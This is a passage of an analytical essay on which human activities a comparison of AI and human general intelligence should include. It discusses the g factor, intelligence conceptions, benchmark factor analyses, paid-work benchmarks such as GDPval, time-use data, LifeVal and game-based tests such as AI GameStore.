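A well-known 1998 estimate put the average correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51, which now looks too high. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found a corrected correlation of 0.22. A reworking of the twentieth-century data had given 0.31. At a correlation of 0.51, ability would account for 26 per cent of the variance in job performance, and at 0.22 for about 5 per cent. Work may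 still draw on g more as it becomes more complex, but ability tests now seem to be rather weak predictors of how well someone does an average job.

Gottfredson explains in a later chapter, *g Theory*, that she had studied populations of jobs, not of people. Her complexity factor therefore shows which features occur together in the same jobs. To find packing's loading in the sense used in the table above, researchers would need a broad sample of people to do packing, legal work and many other activities. Nobody can run that study, because people have already sorted themselves into different jobs and, as Gottfredson says, it is hard to tell whether one person is smarter as an electrician than another is as a doctor. Her analysis also included ratings of how much verbal and numerical aptitude each job needs, so the factor depends partly on what the raters already thought of as mental work.

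These data don't include unpaid activities. For those, Gottfredson predicts that g loadings will be highest for complex practical tasks, such as repairing an engine, and lowest for simple tasks that depend on feelings and relationships. By that reasoning, a payroll clerk draws on g less when she calms an upset colleague than when she works out his pay.

That may be true, but poor scoring would produce the same result, and it could explain some of the gap between accounts and people skills. Suppose skill at calming colleagues correlates 0.6 with g, but our only measure of it is a rating from whoever was in the room. If three-quarters of the variation in those ratings is noise, the correlation we observe will be 0.6 × √0.25, or 0.3. Pay calculations are right or wrong, so if they had the same true correlation, we would observe almost the full 0.6. Gottfredson herself reports that g predicts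 performance better when researchers measure performance objectively, with samples of actual work, than when they ask supervisors.

### What people call intelligent

Psychologists can also ask people what they mean by intelligence. In *People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, Sternberg (1980) and his colleagues asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket and waiting for trains to list typical behaviours. In the version they published the next year, the behaviours that lay people considered intelligent fell into three groups: practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence. Social competence included admitting mistakes and being on time for appointments, which no standard intelligence test measures. For experts, the three groups were verbal intelligence, problem solving and practical intelligence.

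This difference is easily overstated. In *Conceptions of Intelligence*, Rabbitt reviews later work and says that experts and lay people "agree surprisingly well" in Sternberg's studies, and that few of them treat intelligence as a single abstract property in the way Jensen recommended. Both groups consider solving problems and using language central to intelligence. They disagree mainly about whether getting on with other people is central too.

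Experts also disagree among themselves. *A Framework for Understanding Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1986) introduces a symposium volume that collects two dozen definitions from researchers in the field. For *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, Sternberg (1985) asked professors of art, business, philosophy and physics to list what an ideally intelligent person in their own field does. Each group described the work it does, with the philosophers stressing following and criticising arguments and the physicists stressing mathematical thinking.

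For *The Organisation of Luo Conceptions of Intelligence* (2001), Grigorenko and colleagues interviewed people in a Luo village in rural Kenya and found four concepts that together cover roughly what English speakers call intelligence. *Rieko* is knowledge and skill, *luoro* is respect, *winjo* is understanding how to handle real-life problems, and *paro* is initiative. The researchers also had children rated on these qualities, and only the ratings for *rieko* correlated with the children's scores on Western-style ability tests and their school marks. A psychologist who relied on those tests would have measured only one of the four qualities the villagers valued.

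If the question is what causes the positive manifold, a defender of g can fairly reply that asking people about a word doesn't reveal how minds work, just as a survey about the word "fish" wouldn't settle whether whales are fish. But choosing activities for a comparison between AI and people is partly a decision about what we value, so the villagers' opinions are as relevant as anyone's. Sternberg (1984) made context part of his theory for a similar reason, asking which behaviours are intelligent for whom, and where.

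Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, tried to widen the list without relying on opinion. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he set out eight signs that an ability is an intelligence in its own right:

- brain damage can destroy it or spare it separately from other abilities
- some people are prodigies at it, or excel at it while struggling with most other things
- it has identifiable core operations, such as telling pitches apart
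- it develops in a characteristic way, up to expert performance
- it has a plausible evolutionary history
- laboratory experiments can separate it from other abilities
- test scores support treating it as separate
- people can encode it in symbols, such as musical notation

Gardner did not require an ability to show every sign on his list to count as an intelligence. Music fits the list very well, since some people who lose their speech after a stroke can still sing or compose, and musical prodigies are familiar. He also included bodily intelligence, which dancers, athletes and surgeons have, along with linguistic, logical, spatial and two personal intelligences.

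Critics answered that music and dance are talents. They argued that someone with no ear for music can lead a competent life, but someone who can't reason or plan will struggle almost everywhere. Gardner accepted the word "talent" as long as people also used it for language and logic. By then the two sides agreed on most of the facts and were arguing over what to call these abilities. An evaluator can include playing the violin on the list without settling that question.

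Gardner's criteria are a loose way to choose activities, though. Recognising faces meets many of them, since brain damage can remove it on its own and it develops early with an obvious evolutionary use, but he doesn't list it as a separate intelligence. Everyday activities also seldom line up with single abilities. Cooking a family dinner takes spatial skill, bodily skill, planning and some knowledge of the family's tastes, so the criteria don't determine whether it belongs in the comparison or how much it should weigh.

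### The general factor in AI scores

Researchers can run the same calculations on machines by treating AI models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Before language models dominated the field, Hernández-Orallo asked whether AI systems that are better at some tasks are also better at others, and whether they must be. He examined the programs entered in a 2015 video-game competition and a set of very simple artificial agents. He did not find Spearman's pattern of weaker correlations among the more able in either group, and he called for more experiments before anyone concluded the opposite.

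The positive manifold is very strong for language models. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the mean correlation was 0.73 and the general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac suggested calling what they found achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to reason about new problems.

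Newer models show much the same pattern. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed scores taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026, covering 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one effort setting, so the same model can appear several times. Among the 96 configurations with complete scores, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component explained 79.4 per cent of the variance. The four benchmarks that stand in for paid professional work or office-style tasks with software tools did not form a separate factor, and they correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with each other.

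Even so, one factor doesn't capture everything. When Zhu hid each of the work benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the other eleven, three factors did slightly better than one, reducing the average squared error by 0.037 on a scale where always guessing the mean would give an error of about 1. With a different family of prediction methods, one factor did better than three. The number of factors researchers report also depends on their rule for deciding which to keep. Zhu mentions one study of 29 models that found three factors and another of 60 models that found eight.

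Krakauer thinks the general factor may be splitting. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 on, when models trained to reason at length arrived. With so few models in the second group, changing a single score could greatly change the result, and Krakauer says the apparent second factor can't be confirmed statistically. Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still has one dominant factor.

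A more basic worry is that the correlations behind the factor could arise without a general capacity inside the models. If we tested children aged five to fifteen together, vocabulary would correlate with shoe size, because both grow with age. Similarly, newer AI models are better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the differences between models on the main factor, and adjusting for it cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to about 60 per cent. (This share comes from a three-factor model, so it isn't the same quantity as the 79.4 per cent.) As Zhu notes, some of what the adjustment removes is real progress, so the lower figure isn't simply the true one. Companies also train their models on overlapping data and work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks, far more than anyone does with a human population. Both practices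 would produce positive correlations.

In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. The scale is convenient for tracking progress over time, but the method assumes a single dimension, so the scale is not evidence that AI ability has only one.

### Activities without a benchmark

If the general factor in AI scores is as strong as Zhu's figures suggest, it might seem that Spearman's principle applies to machines and that any varied set of benchmarks would measure how general a system is.

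This doesn't follow, because a factor analysis covers only the columns in its table. Putting a child to bed has no column, so it has no correlations and no loading, and we can't infer what its loading would be from the strength of the correlations among the other columns. Adding a column may not help either. If researchers added chopping an onion, and every language model scored 0 because none of them has hands, the scores wouldn't vary, and the formula for their correlation with any other column would divide zero by zero. The researchers would have to drop the column, and the first component would still capture 79.4 per cent of the variance in the remaining columns.

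We have better grounds for inferring other abilities from test scores in people than in machines. A psychologist who uses a vocabulary test to predict how someone will cope with an unfamiliar office job can point to studies comparing test scores with job performance in many thousands of people, though the correlation may be only about 0.22. The people studied also had human brains and bodies and had grown up among other people, so whatever helped them do well on the test was probably of some use elsewhere. Deep Blue showed how badly this inference can fail for a machine. It could fail if a system had every one of Thomson's hundred small abilities that the benchmarks draw on, but none of those that only other activities need.

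Correlations also don't show how well a system does compared with people. Imagine three AI systems that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 at filing taxes and 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07 at cooking, where 1 is the human standard. The two activities correlate perfectly, and the first system ranks first however we weight them. A buyer could use either test to pick the best of the three, and in that sense Spearman was right that the choice of test doesn't matter. But the first system's generality score G can be anything from 0.09 to 0.9, depending on how much each activity counts, so the choice does matter to someone who wants to know whether that system matches people in general.

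Evaluators could learn more by looking for tests that correlate weakly with the others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. It treats this result partly as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing, and therefore proposes new tests of distinct, basic mental abilities. Researchers could do the same with ordinary activities. Suppose they built a test of calming an upset colleague, scored by the colleague's own report a day later. If it correlated 0.9 with the existing benchmarks, they could use those benchmarks to rank models on it and wouldn't need to run it often. If it correlated 0.1 and the scoring was reliable, no existing benchmark could replace it, and omitting it would leave out something people do that the other tests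 don't measure.

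## Should only paid work count?

An evaluator who can't get a list of activities from psychology could instead count whatever people do for pay. Employers and clients have already priced those activities and decided what counts as doing them well enough. OpenAI's definition of AGI and the one a panel of forecasters used in 2026 both follow this rule, though they differ on which paid work to count.

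### From the employment test to "economically valuable work"

The rule that only paid work counts goes back at least to 2005. That year Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*). Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs the programs could do.

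Nilsson meant all kinds of jobs. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), the slides for a Stanford lecture, he listed 22 and asked whether machines could take them over. The list includes paralegal, geographer and computer programmer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. He saw jobs as a demanding sample of what people can do, not as all of it. *What is AGI?* (2013), an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranks the employment test above Wozniak's coffee test and Goertzel's suggestion that a robot should enrol at a university and earn a degree.

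OpenAI's Charter dropped the idea of a sample and defined AGI as a system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", whatever else it can or can't do. That phrase certainly covers roofing, and arguably covers a parent's cooking, which saves the household the price of a restaurant meal. But *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of "economically valuable tasks", draws only on paid occupations that people do mostly on a computer.

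The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave forecasters a much more exact rule. In every primarily non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert on the panel saw an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if that happened, expected it in 2050.

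A machine that beats nine professionals in ten at every desk job but can't lift a plate would meet the panel's definition if it were cheap enough, but it would fail as a dishwasher on Nilsson's list. A machine that outperformed people at 95 per cent of all jobs, including roofing, but was hopeless at marriage counselling would very probably meet the Charter's definition but not the panel's. The panel's cost limit would also rule out a machine that could do everything required but cost six times as much as human labour. That limit makes sense for predicting when employers will switch to machines, but it has nothing to do with what a machine can do.

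### Why start with jobs?

One advantage of counting only paid work is that lists of its activities already exist. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, describes about 20,000 activities in more than 900 occupations. Many entries combine several activities, so Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), in *Where can AI be used?*, split them into nearly 16,000 simpler ones, such as selecting a method.

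Paid work also covers a wide range of abilities. The essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* begins its description of human abilities with jobs, because people are already paid to do most of what AI is expected to do, from advancing science to carrying out a cyberattack. A tutor, an advice nurse, a salesperson and a chief executive need quite different abilities, and a machine that could do all four jobs would have to be fairly general.

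If only paid work counts, evaluators can use wages to weight tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues price each GDPval task by multiplying the hours a professional needs by the occupation's median hourly wage. At $40 an hour, a five-hour report is worth $200 and a half-hour email $20. An evaluator could give the report ten times the weight of the email without judging how much either matters.

Employers and clients also supply a standard for judging work, since they already have to accept or reject it. A payroll clerk's manager can say whether this month's payroll is good enough, but nobody signs off on the clerk's work when she helps her son with long division at home.

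Many people who ask about AGI want to know whether they will keep their jobs. A measure meant to answer that question can reasonably ignore unpaid cooking, since no one loses a job when AI helps a parent make dinner. Concern about jobs is therefore a good reason to measure paid work, but not to call the result generality.

### Two benchmarks of paid work

Even if only paid work counts, a system's measured performance can depend heavily on the benchmark. In October 2025 two groups published benchmarks of paid computer work. The best AI system on one matched or beat professionals almost half the time, while the best on the other succeeded one time in forty.

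The higher score came from GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product, and looked in each for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60 per cent of its tasks were digital, weighting tasks by factors such as importance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations. Experienced professionals, including a lawyer, a nurse and an industrial engineer, turned their own past work into tasks. Others in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, to be at least as good as the expert's in 47.6 per cent of cases.

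In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on whole freelance projects. They bought samples of finished work from freelancers, mostly through the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, product design and game development. Each agent received the client's brief and the input files. Evaluators decided whether its result met the brief as well as the freelancer's had, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The best agent met this standard in 2.5 per cent of projects, or about six out of 240.

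| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Where the work comes from | 44 mostly digital occupations | Freelance projects in 23 categories |
| Number of items | 1,320 tasks, of which experts graded 220 | 240 projects |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours (graded tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Median price | $175 (graded tasks) | $200 |
| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Both scores are a year old, and OpenAI alone has released several newer models, so neither score describes today's systems. They still show how much results can differ between two measures of paid work.

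The standard of comparison explains little of this gap, because both benchmarks test roughly whether the machine's product is at least as good as the professional's. Task length probably explains more. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and their results fell steadily as the tasks got longer. If a system gets each part of a job right 70 per cent of the time and a single bad part spoils the whole, it will succeed at 49 per cent of two-part tasks (0.7²) but only about 3 per cent of ten-part projects (0.7¹⁰). I made these numbers up, and real mistakes aren't independent of one another, but the example shows how the same skill could produce both scores.

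The kind of work differs too. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration, at which models were already good. That description is somewhat incomplete, since GDPval also includes design files, audio and video. But design and audio-visual work make up a much larger share of their own index, and freelancers sell a different mix of work from what salaried employees do. Even within GDPval, the strongest models came close to the experts in government and retail but did badly in some other sectors.

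Mazeika and colleagues point out that their index, on which AI scored 2.5 per cent, compares AI with the whole remote economy, which combines the skills of many specialists. A freelance architect who could complete every project in her own category and none in the other 22 would score about 4 per cent if the projects were spread evenly over the categories. On GDPval, an expert who matched her colleagues half the time in her own occupation and never in the other 43 would score about 1 per cent. These figures are rough, as most people can do some work outside their own field. But they suggest that the scores that put AI far behind the workforce also put it close to a single specialist on the index and far ahead of one on GDPval. Anyone who uses paid work to compare AI with "people" should therefore specify whether they mean one person or a whole economy.

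Both benchmarks also exclude paid work that is physical or depends on dealing with other people. They would therefore test the payroll clerk's calculations but not how she calmed her colleague or trained the new hire. GDPval's instructions also specify exactly what to produce, whereas finding that out is often part of the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

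Sampling only digital work probably also makes AI look more capable than it is. Cai and colleagues matched more than 13,000 AI applications and 20.8 million robots to the activities they help with. They estimate that 72 per cent of AI's market value is in activities involving information and 12 per cent is in physical ones. Excluding physical work therefore leaves out an area where AI has so far sold much less, although sales don't measure ability.

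### The rest of the day

For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers phoned about 6,100 people aged 15 and over during 2025 and asked what they had done the previous day. A government shutdown left a gap from 30 September to 11 November. The table groups the hours reported in the Bureau's *Time spent in detailed primary activities*. People slept for an average of 9.03 hours a day, counting naps and sleepless spells, which leaves 14.97 waking hours.

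| Activity | Hours per day | Share of waking time |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work, including commuting and job search | 3.32 | 22% |
| Household activities | 1.99 | 13% |
| Shopping and using services | 0.69 | 5% |
| Caring for and helping others | 0.64 | 4% |
| Leisure and sports | 5.16 | 34% |
| (of which watching television) | (2.61) | (17%) |
| Eating and drinking | 1.21 | 8% |
| Everything else | 1.95 | 13% |

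So the employment test, which counts every job, covers 22 per cent of waking time. If we measure work by hours, a system could satisfy the Charter's "most" by doing just over half of that work, or about 11 per cent of waking time. The forecasting panel's rule also covers only part of the 22 per cent. The survey doesn't separate desk jobs from physical ones, but if desk jobs made up half of all working hours, the panel's rule would cover at most 11 per cent of waking time.

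These averages cover everyone, including pensioners and students, and every day of the week. Full-time employees average 8.5 hours on weekdays when they work. For the payroll clerk, who is awake for 16 hours on a Tuesday, that is 53 per cent of her waking time. The paid-work rule therefore covers much more of her day than of her retired father's.

Household activities, shopping and caring for others add up to 3.32 hours, the same as paid work. Women average 3.92 hours of this unpaid work and 2.84 of paid work, while men average 2.69 and 3.82. Counting only paid work therefore includes 59 per cent of men's work but only 42 per cent of women's.

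The rule can also treat two identical dinners differently. The survey classes cooking at home as a household activity and a restaurant cook's shift as work. Suppose two neighbours each cook dinner for their own family. If they started paying each other to cook those dinners, both dinners would enter the comparison, though neither neighbour would have gained a new skill.

A defender of the employment test could reply that a machine able to do every job can do a restaurant cook's, so it can presumably make dinner at home too. The jobs of cleaners, nannies, drivers and bookkeepers cover much of the other unpaid work, and Nilsson's list included a dishwasher, a housekeeping cleaner and a home health aide. I find this reply fairly convincing for Nilsson's version of the rule, but it doesn't help the panel's rule or GDPval, because most of these jobs are physical. It is also weaker where the unpaid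 work depends on knowing a particular person. A nanny can put a child to bed, for example, but she may not know which stories upset the child. The reply also doesn't cover most leisure, which takes up 34 per cent of people's waking time and whose result, if any, is the person's own enjoyment.

### Putting a price on unpaid life

In November 2026 OpenAI researchers published a benchmark of unpaid activities. Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026), in *LifeVal*, took their activities from the American survey and from the Multinational Time Use Study, which combines surveys from 25 countries. They removed work because GDPval already covers it. Their paper is inconsistent about the age of these data. The methods section gives 2024 for the American survey and 2020 for the multinational one, while the section on limitations has both ending in 2021. (The American survey itself has continued, as the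 2025 hours above show.)

Yang and colleagues decided against weighting the activities by hours for two reasons. Some tasks are rare or quick but have large consequences, such as preparing a tax return or choosing health insurance. Others take up much of the day but leave little for a model to do. A model can give advice about sleeping and eating, they write, but "it cannot sleep for you or eat for you". For jobs, they would have multiplied hours by wages, but most of what people do for themselves has no comparable wage.

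The researchers asked people to imagine a perfect "digital superassistant" that could give advice and carry out tasks on a computer but do nothing physical. For each of up to 30 activities, respondents gave the most they would have paid for its help over the whole of 2025. The researchers recruited people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and income, and 3,837 completed the survey. The estimates use only the answers of the 1,826 who passed all five checks of attention and understanding, and this smaller group may not resemble the population even if the original sample did.

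Scaled up to the United States, the answers come to about $1.7 trillion a year across 148 activity categories. Household activities and services account for $505 billion of this, caring for others for $329 billion, and education for $190 billion. Socialising and leisure come to $77 billion, and eating and drinking to $3 billion.

Yang and colleagues then divided a target of 800 tasks among the categories in proportion to these sums, rounding down, so a category with less than one eight-hundredth of the total got none. The 148 categories are those that were allotted at least one task, for a total of 702. The researchers have tested models on 169 tasks so far. To write a task, contributors had to have done the same thing several times themselves and lived with the results for over a year. They supplied a request, a scoring guide, and background about themselves, including real ChatGPT conversations.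 The model then works in simulated websites and accounts, where it might have to deal with an email containing someone's medical results.

Another model, GPT-5.6, does the scoring. In a check of 30 tasks, it gave an average of 84.2 per cent of the available points, compared with 83.6 per cent from human graders, and the two sets of grades correlated at 0.86. All five models tested, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, are from OpenAI. No friend, spouse or hired assistant attempted the tasks for comparison, so even a perfect score would show only that a model had satisfied the contributors' guides, not whether another person could have done better or worse.

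Models earned a third of the points in the scoring guide that depended only on facts in the user's earlier conversations, compared with 56 per cent when the task supplied the fact directly. This bears on the defence of the employment test, because much of helping someone with their own life is remembering what they have already said, and a test of work for strangers, with complete instructions, would hardly measure that.

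LifeVal covers only the digital side of home life. An older benchmark, *BEHAVIOR-1K*, covers the physical side. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected about 2,000 activities from time-use surveys and WikiHow, then asked 1,461 people how much they wanted a robot to do each one. Scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked near the top and playing games at the bottom. The 909 most wanted activities, plus 91 from an earlier version, became 1,000 chores for simulated robots in simulated homes, shops and offices. AI programs of the time were tested on a few of these chores and could do them only when people had built in a good deal of knowledge about the task.

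If a comparison between AI and people includes only the activities people would hand over or pay for help with, it will tend to exclude the ones they most enjoy, because people are least willing to hand those over. Game-playing scored low in Li and colleagues' study because people want to keep doing it themselves, which has no bearing on whether playing well takes intelligence. The two criteria are sensible for designing a robot and an assistant, respectively.

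### Wages, hours and willingness to pay

Activities can be weighted by wages, hours or stated prices, with very different results. Weighting by wages gives every unpaid activity a weight of zero. Hours and stated prices also give different results from each other. The next table compares each category's share of the 11.65 waking hours a day that people don't spend on paid work with its share of LifeVal's $1.7 trillion. The two sources draw their categories slightly differently, so the match is approximate.

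| Unpaid activity | Share of hours | Share of willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Household activities | 17% | 29% |
| Caring for and helping others | 5% | 19% |
| Education | 4% | 11% |
| Leisure and sports | 44% | 6% |
| Eating and drinking | 10% | 0.2% |

Leisure counts eight times as much as caring for others when activities are weighted by the hours people spend on them, but about a third as much when they are weighted by willingness to pay.

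Wages are prices that people actually pay, which is an advantage. But they depend on how many others can do the work as well as how much it is needed, and they are a poor guide to which tasks are hard for AI. GDPval's graded tasks work out to about $42 an hour and the Remote Labor Index's projects to about $22, yet AI did far better on GDPval. Part of the pay gap may be due to who does the work and where, since GDPval uses American wages and the Remote Labor Index uses what freelancers reported. The AI being tested can also lower wages. If cheap AI cut the pay for bookkeeping from $30 an hour to $5, bookkeeping would lose five-sixths of its weight just as AI mastered it. An evaluator can prevent this by using wages from a fixed base year, but then has to defend the choice of year.

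Counting hours treats everyone's day equally, whatever they earn, and the data already exist. But it has the same problem with machines. Yang and colleagues mention that household appliances reduced the time people spend on laundry, which now takes an average of ten minutes a day. Counting hours also misses whatever people do while doing something else, because the main tables of the American survey record one activity at a time. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, adults who live with a child under 13 spend 5.1 hours a day looking after a child while mainly doing something else, such as cooking or watching television. The table above counts all of that time under the main activity.

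Weighting activities by willingness to pay can reflect the importance of a rare task, which weighting by hours can't. But it also gives more weight to people with more money. If one respondent would pay $2,000 for help with her investments and ten others would each pay $100 for help with claiming benefits, investments get twice the weight. Yang and colleagues limit this effect by capping the top 5 per cent of answers for each activity. They also acknowledge that the answers depend on the wording of the survey and on what respondents imagine such an assistant could do. Their ranking only moderately matched household spending, wages and how people feel during each activity, with an R² of about 0.4.

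The $1.7 trillion total needs particular care because respondents priced each activity separately and never had to keep within a budget. Their average answers add up to about $6,400 per person per year, but someone who would pay $50 for help with any one of a hundred activities may not have $5,000 to spend on all of them. Adding up separate answers also produces higher totals for categories that the survey splits into more items. Volunteering, which takes seven minutes of the average day, comes to $100 billion, more than socialising and leisure. One reason may be that the survey lists volunteers' computer use, teaching and telephone calls as separate items.

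None of the three methods gives much weight to reading a child a bedtime story. No employer pays a parent for it. On a given day only 2 per cent of people read to a child in their household, for about half an hour each, so the average over everyone is about half a minute (0.01 hours). A mother who loves doing it might well offer $0 for help, because she wants to keep doing it herself.

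## Do games test general intelligence?

If only paid work counts, the half hour the payroll clerk spends on a video game has no weight. But AI researchers have used games as tests since the early days of the field, starting with chess, and two benchmarks from 2026 consist entirely of games. AI GameStore uses imitations of popular phone and computer games, while ARC-AGI-3 uses games invented so that nobody could have practised them.

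### Why researchers use games

Games are easy to score. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which introduced a platform where AI models play one another, says games give "a clear, unambiguous signal of success". Models can memorise the answers to a fixed set of questions, and human judges disagree about which answer is better. A match largely avoids both problems.

Chess has further advantages as a test. Its rules are exact enough to program in full, and a machine can play without hands or any knowledge of the world outside the board. Human opponents are available at every level, and ratings rank them by strength. A program can also lose ten thousand games overnight without harming anyone, whereas mistakes in looking after a child can cause harm.

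Most activities lack these features. When the clerk calms an upset colleague, she has no rule book and no final score, and part of her skill is working out what would count as success. A machine can become very good at chess without having to work that out.

### What the victories at chess and Go showed

Search had been enough for Deep Blue to win at chess. Go was harder for programs because a player has far more moves to choose from at each turn. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined search with estimates of how promising each position was, which it had learned to make from records of human games and from playing against itself.

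AlphaGo was a real advance because it learned to evaluate positions, a skill that Go players often call intuition and that few of them could write down as rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark, attributes AI's success at games like Go to "memorization-and-retrieval shortcuts". That seems an unfair description of AlphaGo, since a game of Go soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. But AlphaGo practised one unchanging game more than any person could in a lifetime, and Chollet's measure of intelligence would give it a lower score for that.

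Neither victory showed generality. On a list of a hundred equally weighted games, a program that plays chess perfectly but none of the other games has a generality score G of 0.01, whether or not critics still regard chess as a sign of intelligence.

Language models now play chess too. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* contrasts them with chess engines such as Stockfish, which evaluate millions of positions per second, and claims that the models' reliance on pattern recognition "mirrors human play". Google makes such models, so it has an interest in the comparison. Language models are more general than Stockfish because they can also write a letter or fill in a tax form, abilities that chess doesn't test.

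Researchers responded to the narrowness of chess programs by testing programs on many games. General Game Playing competitions, which date from the mid-2000s, prevented entrants from designing a program for one particular game. The Arcade Learning Environment, which the AGI Society lists among the longer-standing benchmarks, tests learning across Atari games. But someone has to choose the games, so the dispute over which activities count becomes a dispute over which games to include.

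### Are better players more intelligent?

Psychologists can check whether a game draws on intelligence by comparing players' skill with their scores on cognitive tests. Better players tend to score higher. Quiroga and colleagues found this for sets of video games, and Kokkinakis and colleagues (2017) found it for League of Legends, an online game between two teams. Burgoyne and colleagues (2016) found it for chess by pooling earlier studies. The correlation is much stronger in Quiroga's work than in the chess studies, and there are several reasons to expect that.

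How well games test general intelligence depends partly on how many games are used. A player's rank in League of Legends reflects a single game, and much of what it takes to earn that rank is useful nowhere else. Combining results from several games cancels out much of what is specific to each, just as combining mental tests does.

The correlation between intelligence and skill at a game also depends on which players are studied. Samples of tournament chess players leave out people who gave up the game early. If intelligence helps people to keep playing, those who remain will be more alike in intelligence than the population is, and intelligence will predict less about which of them wins. Suppose skill at a game correlates 0.5 with intelligence in the whole population, but the standard deviation of intelligence is only half as large among serious players. Among those players the correlation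 drops to about 0.28.

Practice also affects who wins. Someone who has studied chess openings for five thousand hours will usually beat a cleverer beginner. A game that is new to everyone removes most of that advantage, so psychologists who want to measure intelligence have good reason to choose unfamiliar games. Studies of chess masters can't remove the advantage this way, because the players already know the game well.

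Whatever the size of the correlations, these studies make it hard to exclude games on the grounds that playing them takes no thought.

### Every game that people could enjoy

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, make the most ambitious case for games. They want to test AI on the "Multiverse of Human Games", which contains every game that people could design and other people could enjoy. It includes chess, football and charades, as well as games that nobody has thought of yet. A machine would learn to play a representative sample of these games, with the same amount of time and experience as the people it is compared with.

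The argument for testing general intelligence with games is that people design games as small versions of situations they face in life. Playing lets people practise planning, navigating and guessing what others intend, and they pass games down partly because this practice is useful. On this view, human games together require nearly every ability that people need, so a machine that could learn all of them would have those abilities.

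Each game also has a probability, which depends on how likely people are to create it and pass it on. These probabilities serve as weights, like the distribution Q in Dhar and colleagues' definition of generality. They give almost no weight to the countless games that a computer could generate but nobody would want to play.

The inference from "people make games" to "games cover life" is doubtful. People also make games to relax, to gamble and to sell advertising, and a phone game can top the charts just because it is hard to stop playing. Games also simplify the activities they depict. In a cooking game, nobody tastes the food and the player doesn't have to make a dinner that a child will like, so a machine could master every such game and still be unable to cook.

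A defender could reply that people might invent a game in which contestants cook real soup for real children, which would count under Ying and colleagues' definition if anyone enjoyed it. But then almost any activity would belong to the Multiverse once someone added points to it, and the argument would no longer give us a reason to test games instead of the activities themselves.

### From 7,500 games to 100

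Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers a small part of this space. They took the top 100 games in each of five categories from Apple's App Store in 15 countries. That makes 7,500 chart places but presumably fewer distinct games, since the same game can be popular in several countries. They also took 500 independent games from Steam, an online shop for computer games. They then kept only games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5.

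A language model then rated each game's suitability based on whether a person could play it in a few minutes, a programmer could write it in JavaScript, and a computer could score it. Games that require extensive game-specific knowledge, such as poker, were unsuitable. A hundred games remained.

The researchers could not use the original games because of copyright, so they had another model write an imitation of each one. They played each imitation and asked for corrections until it worked. To check how close the imitations were, they showed clips of the originals for ten games to 25 people, who rated the similarity of the game mechanics at 85.6 out of 100, compared with 16.8 for clips of unrelated games.

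The human standard came from 106 people recruited online, with an average age of 39. Each played ten randomly chosen games, once each, for 120 seconds, so on average only ten or eleven people played each game.

Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. They were too slow to play in real time, so a harness paused the game after every second of play. During each pause, the model received recent screenshots and its notes, then chose its key presses for the next second in steps of 0.2 seconds. Two minutes of play required 120 pauses, and many models took at least 20 minutes to finish.

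For each game, the researchers calculated

score = 100 × (model's points / median human points)

and then raised anything below 1 to 1 and lowered anything above 10,000 to 10,000. They combined the hundred scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them and so lets a few very low ones drag the result down. The best model reached 8.5 per cent of the human median. (An appendix has 8.26 for GPT-5.2, the highest figure in its comparison of all hundred games.) The top six models were too close together to separate statistically.

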